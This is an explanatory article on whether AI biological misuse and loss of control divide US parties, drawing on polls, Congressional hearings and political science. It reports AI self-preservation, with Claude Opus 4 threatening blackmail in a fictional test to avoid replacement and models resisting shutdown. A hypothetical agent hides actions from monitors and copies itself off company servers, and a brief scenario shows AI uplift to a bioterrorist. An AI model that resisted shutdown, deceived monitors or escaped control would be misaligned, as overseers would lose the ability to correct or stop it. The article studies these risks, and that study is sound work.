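# Biological misuse and loss of control of advanced AI as a party question in US politics

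## What are the two risks, and what would make them partisan?

Many researchers associate biological misuse and loss of control with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Biological misuse, or biorisk, means that a person or group uses AI to make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Congress and state legislatures have debated both risks since 2023. Each party has members who want strict rules for AI developers and members who want few.

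Legislators often address the two dangers in one bill. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, covers both with a single definition of "catastrophic risk". According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the term means the risk that a frontier model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A vote for such a bill doesn't show which danger concerned the legislator, although the two work differently and could produce different politics.

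### Biological misuse

Suppose a man with a grudge has some college biology and little laboratory training. He asks an AI model to plan a project, explain the technical literature and work out why his experiments keep failing. He buys custom DNA from a company that checks neither the order nor the customer, grows a virus and releases it in a crowded place. The AI's uplift is how much it improved his chance of success compared with the tools he already had, such as a search engine. Researchers disagree about how large that uplift is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2026) notes that a novice must still acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand.

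Uplift also matters in law. SB 53 (text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

In biological misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm, which resembles a problem governments have worked on for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons, and police, intelligence agencies and health officials already have roles in preventing an attack. A member of Congress can therefore support a biosecurity bill without holding any view about how AI will develop.

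The same facts can be used to argue for light regulation. If the obstacles are physical and the attacker is human, Congress could rely on criminal law and on DNA synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA check what sequence a customer orders and who the customer is. AI developers would need few new rules. Bengio and colleagues add that some of the capabilities that could help an attacker also help medical research, and that most specialized biological AI tools are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Restricting them would burden many legitimate scientists. Supporters of stricter rules answer that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

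### Loss of control

The second risk, loss of control, could arise without anyone intending harm. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a broad goal, a cloud computing account and permission to run code. Training has rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, and being switched off would prevent it from finishing this one. It hides some of its actions from the software that monitors it and copies itself to servers outside the company, where it keeps working after the engineers shut down the original.

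Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. The system must have capabilities that could undermine control, such as long-range planning and deception. It must have a propensity to use them for that purpose. And people must deploy it where it has enough access to do damage. A small experiment helps explain the propensity. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. Researchers call a system with such goals misaligned.

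Experts disagree sharply about how likely the full scenario is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026, before that summer's incidents, that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Laboratory tests have not settled the disagreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), funded by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with advanced AI, describes tests in which models resisted shutdown. It also gives the critics' reply that many such tests use artificial settings or prompts that invite the behavior, and that showing a model can do something does not show that it is likely to do so in ordinary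 use.

Loss of control is harder to explain politically than biological misuse because there is no attacker to arrest. Institutions built to deal with weapons also have no obvious role when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended. A politician can blame the company that built the system, which gives the issue some appeal to people who already distrust large technology firms. But she must also persuade voters that a forecast of such harm is credible. The Federation of American Scientists describes the resulting dilemma in terms both camps could accept, warning that rules written too early may lock in the wrong remedy but that waiting too long may allow irreversible harm.

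### The AI issues that share the same bills

Most AI politics concerns issues other than these two risks. In *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm Goodwin contrasted the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns." Four other issues repeatedly appear alongside the two risks in bills and campaigns.

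| Issue | The harm | Who or what causes it | A typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | An epidemic or mass poisoning | A person or group using AI | Model safeguards, DNA synthesis screening |
| Loss of control | AI systems that people cannot stop | The AI system itself | Testing, incident reports, limits on development |
| Children's safety | Harm to minors from chatbots and similar products | Companies' design choices | Age checks, liability |
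| Jobs | Lost work or lower pay | Employers that adopt AI | Retraining, notice of layoffs |
| Data centers | Higher power bills, water use, noise | Developers and utilities | Zoning, electricity pricing |
| Deepfakes | Fraud, fake sexual images, false political ads | People using AI to imitate others | Criminal penalties, labels |

To tell whether someone supports a bill because of these two risks, one can ask whether their stated reason would still apply if AI could neither help build a pathogen nor escape its operators. If a senator defends state AI laws because one of them protects children from chatbots, her reason would still apply. Her vote may help people who worry about loss of control, but it is not evidence that she worries about it herself.

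### How Congress and campaign money work

A bill in Congress normally goes first to a committee, a smaller group of members with authority over a subject. A bill on AI-assisted pathogens may go to a committee that handles health or defense, while a bill on AI developers usually goes to one that handles commerce. Each committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, so most bills fail there without any member voting against them.

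Because of the filibuster, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to proceed in the Senate. Certain budget bills can pass by simple majority, but Senate rules let members strike out provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but a Republican president can still veto their bills, and a majority of fewer than 60 senators still needs Republican votes for most bills.

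These hurdles lead members to attach unrelated provisions to must-pass bills, chiefly the annual defense authorization and the bills that fund the government. Few colleagues will vote down a whole bill over one provision, so a yes vote is very weak evidence that a member supports any particular provision.

Much of the fight over AI concerns preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 30 days. A state could still require reports within 15 days if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Supporters of a ceiling argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small developers most and that AI models cross state lines. Opponents reply that Congress rarely acts quickly, so a ceiling set by weak federal rules could leave a gap for years. Some opponents care mainly about states'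 right to govern themselves, whatever the subject.

Money enters through two kinds of organization, super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Super PACs grew out of two 2010 court rulings, *Citizens United v. FEC* and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, and must disclose their donors. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work, usually without naming its donors. If a wealthy person gives to a 501(c)(4) group and the group gives to a super PAC, the public filing may show only the group's name. A super PAC may also advertise on any subject, so one whose donors care about AI rules may run advertisements about immigration or health care.

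### What could turn the risks into a party question

Political scientists have several accounts of how an issue becomes associated with a party. One is issue ownership, a theory of campaigns that Petrocik set out in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (1996). A party owns an issue when voters think it "is better able to 'handle'" the problem than its opponent (Petrocik, quoted in Stubager and Slothuus 2013). In this theory, candidates talk about the issues their party owns and avoid the rest. Petrocik examined news reports, voters' lists of important problems and the presidential vote from 1960 to 1992, and found that election results varied with which problems voters had in mind.

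Warner recently reported, in *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*, that US voters trust Democrats more on the environment, health care, education and the safety net, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defense and low taxes. Biological misuse could fit either party's list, as a health problem for Democrats or a defense problem for Republicans. Loss of control fits neither, so issue ownership theory would suggest that both parties are more likely to neglect it than to fight over it. Ownership by a party would have both benefits and drawbacks for advocates. Egan, in *Partisan Priorities*, found that parties in power give their owned issues more money and legislation, but perform no better on them and tend to ignore what citizens want.

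In a second account, voters who know little about a subject take cues from leaders they trust. Angus Campbell and colleagues, in *The American Voter* (1960), described party loyalty as a screen through which people perceive politics. John Zaller developed this idea in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), arguing that attentive voters in both parties move in the same direction when their leaders agree, but follow their own side and diverge when leaders split. In Geoffrey Cohen's experiments, reported in *Party Over Policy* (2003), students backed a generous or a harsh welfare plan largely according to which party they believed supported it. But John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) found that people who received detailed information about a policy relied on it at least as much as on party cues. Republican and Democratic voters may agree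 on a new issue such as loss of control only because their leaders have not yet given them a reason to differ.

Leaders may also find allies in the other party whose reasons they do not share. The best-known account of such alliances is Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from them because legal sellers had to close. Opponents of AI regulation sometimes apply the idea to large developers, which could afford compliance costs that smaller rivals could not. But allies can have different motives without any of them seeking profit. Woods (1925), in a review of the social scientist Stuart Rice's *Farmers and Workers in American Politics*, described the book's subject as the "more or less incongruous alliances" between two groups with different interests. In AI policy, the Federation of American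 Scientists suggests that people who consider AI overhyped and people who fear losing control of it could both support better testing, more transparency and more technical staff in government. Such a cross-party coalition can win one vote and break up over the next if a bill's wording forces its members to choose between their reasons.

### Measuring the gap between the parties

Party difference is the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who vote yes or agree with a statement. For a vote in Congress, counting only members who vote:

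**Party difference = 100 × | Democratic yes ÷ (Democratic yes + no) − Republican yes ÷ (Republican yes + no) |**

In a hypothetical Senate with 50 members from each party, a bill supported by 45 Democrats (90%) and 15 Republicans (30%) has a party difference of 60 points. It also has the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, so a bill can become law despite a wide gap between the parties. Small gaps in opinion polls need caution because, with random samples of 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 7 points on an evenly divided question.

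The formula goes back to Rice. *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting* (Cox and Poole, 2002) explains its main weakness, which is that a large gap can arise either because leaders press their members to vote together or because the members of each party already think alike. Cox and Poole estimated each House member's usual position from left to right, calculated the gap those positions would predict on a given vote, and looked for votes where the real gap differed from the prediction by more than chance would allow. In the House elected in 1976, they found such party effects on 28% of close votes, half the share that an earlier method had produced. Party pressure was higher on procedural votes than on ordinary ones, which is a reason to treat a procedural vote on an AI bill as weak evidence of what members think about AI.

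An alternative is the party unity vote, which Voteview's *Party Unity Scores* defines as a vote in which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other. This measure can overstate or understate how divided the parties are. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans vote in favor, it counts as a party unity vote even though the gap is only 4 points. A vote with 95% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans in favor has a 40-point gap but doesn't count, because majorities of both parties are on the same side.

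Recorded votes, or roll calls, are useful evidence because members must choose and the choice has consequences. But leaders decide what reaches the floor, and bills that pass by voice vote leave no individual record. Rice, in *Some Applications of Statistical Method to Political Research*, called a vote "a behavioristic index, crude and discrete in form, of a subjective variable." Cosponsorship, or adding one's name to a colleague's bill, can reveal support for proposals that never get a vote. But it takes little effort, and a missing name may mean opposition, indifference or a busy office. Of the three, only public statements give reasons, and members choose those reasons to suit an audience. The best evidence that a member acted because of biological misuse or loss of control is a statement naming that danger before the vote, followed by a vote that hurt her standing in her own party.

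## Do voters and members of Congress divide by party on these risks?

Democratic voters worry about advanced AI more than Republican voters do, but in October 2026 majorities of both groups thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. Members of Congress are more divided by party than voters are. Neither fact is much evidence of how people view biological misuse or loss of control, because someone who wants AI regulated may be thinking of jobs, chatbots or electricity prices.

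### Voters on catastrophe and human control

In a poll conducted from October 9 to 13, 2026, by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans said there was a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. These figures come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carried ABC's report. The respondents were 2,545 adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. Ipsos (2026) put the margin of error at 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 points for questions that only half the respondents received.

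The 16-point difference between the parties is too large to attribute to chance in a sample with a few hundred respondents from each. Still, most Democrats did not call the risk high, and nearly a quarter of Republicans did. The question also did not specify how extinction would happen, so respondents might have pictured an engineered virus, machines that resist being shut down, or a nuclear war that AI helped to start.

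Two other items in the poll are less about loss of control than they sound. Some 62% of adults saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which describes dependence on a tool. And 73%, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, something either a criminal using a chatbot or an AI agent acting against its operators' wishes could do.

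Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said "keeping AI under human control" should be an extremely or very important goal in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults overall gave it one of those ratings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults for the poll from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

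Respondents from both parties appear to agree on loss of control, but the question was easy to agree with because hardly anyone favors AI that people cannot control, and respondents did not have to give up anything in exchange. They rated protecting workers about as highly. The Associated Press interviewed a truck driver from rural Minnesota for the story. He brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to wipe out humanity, but he worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job.

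A person can also rate human control as very important and oppose new rules. They may think that companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their products under control, or that the United States would be in more danger if China built the most powerful systems first. President Trump has argued that slowing down would give China an advantage, and Republicans in the poll were more likely than Democrats to call competition with other countries highly important. Although Democrats and Republicans agreed about human control, they differed on pace, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly.

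### Voters on regulation

Republicans and Democrats differ more on the questions about regulation than on the one about extinction, but most in both parties still give the same answer. In the table below, the figures on pace come from the AP-NORC poll and the rest from the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll.

| What respondents said | Democrats | Republicans | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of people being unable to decide without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 |
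| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Would oppose a new data center in their community | 81% | 58% | 23 |
| Federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The widest gap concerns inequality, on which the parties disagreed long before AI. The 26-point gap on regulation may also reflect more than views on AI, because people who say the federal government is not doing enough are partly judging those who run it. 92% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and some of them would probably have faulted his administration's record on almost any subject. About six in ten Republicans identified with his MAGA movement, and 80% of that group approved of his handling of AI. Other Republicans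 were split, with 49% approving and 50% disapproving.

The party gap was smaller when a poll asked about a specific rule and didn't mention the government's performance. Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* reports a 12-point gap on requiring a safety review before companies release new AI models, less than half the gap in the ABC poll. Penta, a consultancy that advises companies on political strategy, took the number from NBC News, which took it from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Advocacy groups can run sound polls, but they choose which questions to ask and have a reason to publicize results that make their proposals look popular with everyone.

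Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party and 39% trusted neither. The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll two weeks later had Democrats ahead by 26% to 19%, with 49% trusting neither. In April the same pollsters had found the parties roughly level. The Democratic lead may be the beginning of what Petrocik would call issue ownership, but seven points is weak evidence of that when about half the public trusts neither party.

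Few voters ranked AI among their main concerns. In the *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll for the news outlet Puck, voters picked their two most important issues from a list of 16. AI was picked by 4%, compared with 46% for the cost of living and 8% for national security. A politician reading these numbers in June could reasonably have concluded that she would lose few votes whatever her position on frontier AI.

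### The exit polls of November 2026

NBC News's exit poll for the midterm elections found that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

Part of the jump from 4% comes from how the polls asked the question. Puck made voters choose among 16 issues, so those who picked AI could not also pick health care or crime. Voters in the exit poll could call AI, inflation and immigration all major factors.

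A more basic problem with using the NBC figures as evidence of concern about catastrophe is that the question combined AI with data centers. A voter worried about well water would give the same answer as one worried about human extinction. So would a construction worker who wants the data center built, because a voter can call data centers a major factor without opposing them. A Democrat who had already decided to vote against Trump's party might also name AI afterwards as one of several reasons.

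A second exit poll suggests that local construction explains much of the concern. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one in their community. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but most self-identified Republicans also opposed them and still voted Republican. In CBS polling from earlier in the year, the public's doubts were mainly about the environment and resources.

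Some voters surely had larger dangers in mind. Two-thirds told NBC that AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat who won re-election to the Senate, spoke in his victory speech of technology executives who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. CBS also found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were the ones who opposed data centers, so the two attitudes are hard to separate after the fact. To measure fear of catastrophe, a pollster would have to ask voters which AI issue had influenced their vote and offer loss of control and biological weapons as answers alongside jobs, children and power bills.

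### How wording and information change answers

People's answers about extinction depend heavily on whether pollsters ask if it is possible, if it is likely, or if it should be prevented. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of adults called the risk high. A month earlier, most Americans in a Politico poll agreed that AI could destroy humanity (Landymore 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 voters surveyed by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute agreed that preventing human extinction by AI should have the same global priority as other dangers to whole societies.

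These results are consistent, because people can think a disaster unlikely and still want protection against it. But an advocate can cite the 70% and an opponent the 33%, each to suggest that the public agrees with them. The YouGov statement also came from a campaigning nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, which had published it two months earlier. It groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which few respondents would dismiss.

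Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in seven countries in December 2025, with 14,239 respondents, 2,012 of them in the United States. An experiment can show more than a single question because researchers can vary the choices and compare the responses. They used quotas for age, gender and education to make each sample resemble the country's population. They first asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Support for regulation in the United States, Britain and China was among the highest.

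Then each respondent chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international, so the researchers could measure how much each feature changed a proposal's chances. Across the seven countries, respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government to company authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

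Left–right ideology made no difference to these choices. They depended on how risky and unpredictable people thought AI was and how much they expected it to affect them personally. This seems to conflict with the 26-point gap in the ABC poll, but differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. Lundgren and Tallberg tested ideology across seven countries together, so a pattern specific to the United States might not show up. Their respondents judged AI in workplaces, policing and war, with no mention of pandemics or of AI systems escaping control. They were also not told which party or president supported a proposal.

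The missing party labels matter most for predicting future opinion, because party cues swayed the students in Cohen's welfare experiments. If Trump's dismissal of AI warnings as a "hoax" becomes the standard Republican line and Democratic leaders repeat the warnings, views that did not divide by ideology in December 2025 might begin to do so. An experiment could test this directly by attaching the parties' names to otherwise identical proposals.

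There is some evidence that people new to the subject change their minds easily. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026 and matched the responses of 89 of them (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar permanent loss of human power rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

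The audience had come to hear Soares speak about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, so it was not a random sample of the public. Soares also co-wrote the study, and some listeners may have given the answer they thought he wanted. The study had no control group, and its questions included an instruction to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. It also has no results by party, but it is consistent with Bullock's finding that detailed information can influence people's views as much as party cues.

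### Two attempts to sort Congress

The division by party is easier to see in Congress, at least on AI in general. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, sorted 256 representatives and senators into those generally critical of AI, those generally positive and those with mixed views. (Her party counts of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and 3 independents add up to 255.) She based the categories on public statements and on bills that members had proposed or sponsored, then emailed every member to check them. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, and she reclassified some members in response.

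Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of each party held the view typical of the other. The parties therefore differed by roughly 55 points in the share who were positive and 45 points in the share who were critical. Republican and Democratic voters were 16 points apart on whether AI is bad for society. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with Mathur's impression that Congress has split more neatly by party than the public has.

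The Republicans Mathur interviewed argued against heavy regulation, but none wanted AI left entirely unregulated, and hostility to safety played little part in their arguments. Tom McClintock of California expected AI to improve life for everyone and wrote, "The less government is involved in this, the better." Vince Fong, also of California, argued that rules written now would stifle innovation before the country had seen the benefits. Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI an economic and national security contest with China.

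More Democrats than Republicans objected to their label. The first version of the database counted a dozen more Democrats as critical, which would have put the share close to 70%. After Mathur's email, their press aides told her that the member's view was more complicated. Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that ignoring the challenges of AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands." He then sent her a statement that began with the exciting innovation AI was unleashing, and she reclassified him as mixed. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member moved from mixed to positive. The database therefore reflects in part how members wanted to appear in June 2026, and a Democrat facing voters in November or a fundraiser in Silicon Valley had reasons to adjust the answer.

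Mathur's sorting of members of Congress has other limits as a guide to the two risks. It leaves out more than half of Congress, and members who say nothing about AI may be less partisan about it than those who speak. Mathur acknowledged that the sorting was subjective. The categories also cover almost any opinion about AI. She took sponsorship of the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to preserve state AI laws, as evidence that a member was critical, and did the same with a complaint about Americans' privacy from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, counted as positive partly because he wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure. None of the members quoted in her article named biological weapons or loss of control. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Mathur that people needed protection from concentrated wealth, the cost of data centers and chatbots that say dangerous things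 to children. Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke of constituents losing their jobs.

A rougher analysis came closer to the subject. An independent analyst paid a few hundred dollars to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, search the web for every current member of Congress's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on three scales: how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how concerned they were about a threat to humanity as a whole, and how much they focused on competition with China. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. The analyst plotted the scores against left–right ratings from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress.

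Few members of Congress took AGI seriously, and whether they did had no visible relationship to ideology. The analyst listed 21 who did: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats. But most of the members who scored highest on the threat to humanity were Democrats. Of those on the list, the analyst judged nine of the ten Democrats, Sanders and four of the ten Republicans to be at least somewhat worried about safety, though one of the four Republicans was a "maybe". The other six Republicans cared mainly about beating China. Nancy Mace of South Carolina had said that losing the AI race would make every other risk seem tame.

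These scores are less reliable than a roll call. The language model that summarized members' views could have misread sarcasm or missed speeches that were never put online, and a second model then converted its summaries into numbers. The analyst called the results noisy and found at least one minor error after cross-checking many of the quotations. The search found no substantial quotations for 151 members. Some judgments rested on little evidence. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list, but he is quoted as saying only that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technological changes, and many people who don't expect anything like AGI believe that too. The list is so short that two or three mistakes could create or hide a party gap.

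Concern may come from technical background rather than party. Three of the most worried members, all Democrats, have some technical training. Bill Foster of Illinois used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies. If they were Republicans, the highest scores would divide differently by party.

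Mathur's result and the analyst's can both be true because they measure different things. Mathur asked, in effect, whether a member likes AI and wants it regulated. The analyst used language models to look for signs that a member expects AI to become far more powerful. A Republican who expects that may conclude that the country should build it faster than China. He would then be classed as positive about AI in the NOTUS database and as serious about AGI in the analyst's. A Democrat may want strict rules on data centers and chatbots but regard AGI as an advertising slogan. The 21 members are also about 4% of Congress, so they could split evenly between the parties without changing the averages for everyone else.

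Neither dataset predicts how members will vote. In July 2025 the Senate, including nearly every Republican, voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### What members said about losing control in June 2025

*Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a June 25, 2025 hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), shows in more detail how members talk about the danger. Eight members of each party attended, and seven of each spoke. The witnesses were defense analyst Thomas Mahnken, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

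Clark told the committee about a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some trials, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he kept it running. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experiment and that Anthropic had not seen the behavior in the real world. Models from other large developers behaved similarly when tested.

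The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. He said neither American nor Chinese AI should go on sale until its makers knew it was safe, and announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own," could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

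Two Republicans raised the same danger. Neal Dunn of Florida was troubled by the blackmail test and the idea that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data. He asked whether he should be worried, and Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Nathaniel Moran of Texas said that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and write their own rules, sometimes in ways people can't control. Beall said that the danger begins when such a system can build its successors, and that government needed to be involved in testing by then. Moran agreed.

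The parties differed mostly over what to do about the risks. Democrats raised two ideas besides Krishnamoorthi's bill. Ro Khanna of California asked about mandatory outside checks for high-risk AI, which Clark thought premature until there were agreed tests, and Seth Moulton of Massachusetts proposed an international agreement similar to the Geneva Conventions. Moran, a Republican, began by saying that American innovators would win if the government got out of their way, and asked which line the United States must not let China cross.

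Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, made the most careful argument for speed. He said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members," and that safety clearly needed attention. But he also said that resources were scarce, and he suspected that putting safety first would slow the country down in a race it had to win. Mahnken agreed, and doubted that anyone in China was holding a similar discussion. Clark disagreed with both, saying that airbags and seat belts had helped carmakers sell more cars and that reliable AI would do the same for American developers.

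Both parties had members who wanted to race to build advanced AI. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, called for the urgency of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. He predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else, but did not address what would happen if that country lost control of the technology.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter published that week, read the hearing as a sign that lawmakers had begun to understand the technology, though its author acknowledged this might be wishful thinking. The committee was created to focus on competition with China, so it may not represent Congress as a whole, and two of its three witnesses had come to warn about loss of control. Members risked nothing by agreeing with them because there was no bill to vote on. Still, the four members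 who spoke most plainly about AI escaping human control were two Democrats and two Republicans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only one party takes the danger seriously.

Biological misuse got much less attention, and no member of either party asked about it. Beall warned of AI systems that could develop incurable viruses, and Clark said that models that become good at science also become good at its dangerous parts, including biological weapons.

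## How did Washington treat these risks from 2023 to early 2025?

Senators of both parties were discussing AI catastrophe two years before the 2025 hearing on China, and several backed plans to license the most capable models. Neither chamber voted on any of those plans, so the parties' votes cannot be compared. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 did take effect, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

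### The Altman hearing and a licensing plan

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He suggested licenses and tests for models above some threshold of capability, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

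Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the idea. He compared AI with nuclear power plants and proposed an agency that could grant developers licenses and revoke them. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing agencies. Under her approach, a company would usually face rules for using AI in ways such as judging job applicants, but not just for building a powerful model.

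Most of the questions concerned other harms. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and called that his own biggest nightmare. Altman responded by discussing jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman replied that the industry could do significant harm to the world in many ways, but he did not describe any of them.

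Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, but his other questions were about elections and companies using personal data to hold people's attention. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put election integrity and company liability in the headline. Other senators asked about songwriters' rights and false information on polling places.

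John Kennedy of Louisiana, another Republican, asked most directly about catastrophe. He told the witnesses to assume that part of the AI field might, deliberately or not, use the technology to kill everyone, and asked what rules they would write. Altman's proposals included a licensing agency and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing in a short legislative framework. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would register with an independent oversight body, test models before release and report serious incidents. The document, from Blumenthal's office, also covers facial recognition, deepfakes, child abuse images, election interference and exports to China. It doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned the same subcommittee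 about biological weapons in July. A licensing body could have dealt with both dangers, but none of the reasons the two senators gave depended on them.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He and Hawley did not introduce a licensing bill before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

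### The Insight Forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, chose to educate senators before writing a bill. With Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine closed AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. More than 150 experts took part, including Altman, Elon Musk, union leaders and civil rights advocates. The second forum included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes most AI rules, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

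One forum dealt directly with catastrophic risks. Rocco Casagrande of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific submitted a statement to it under the heading "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." The four senators listed the forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" in their May 2024 policy roadmap.

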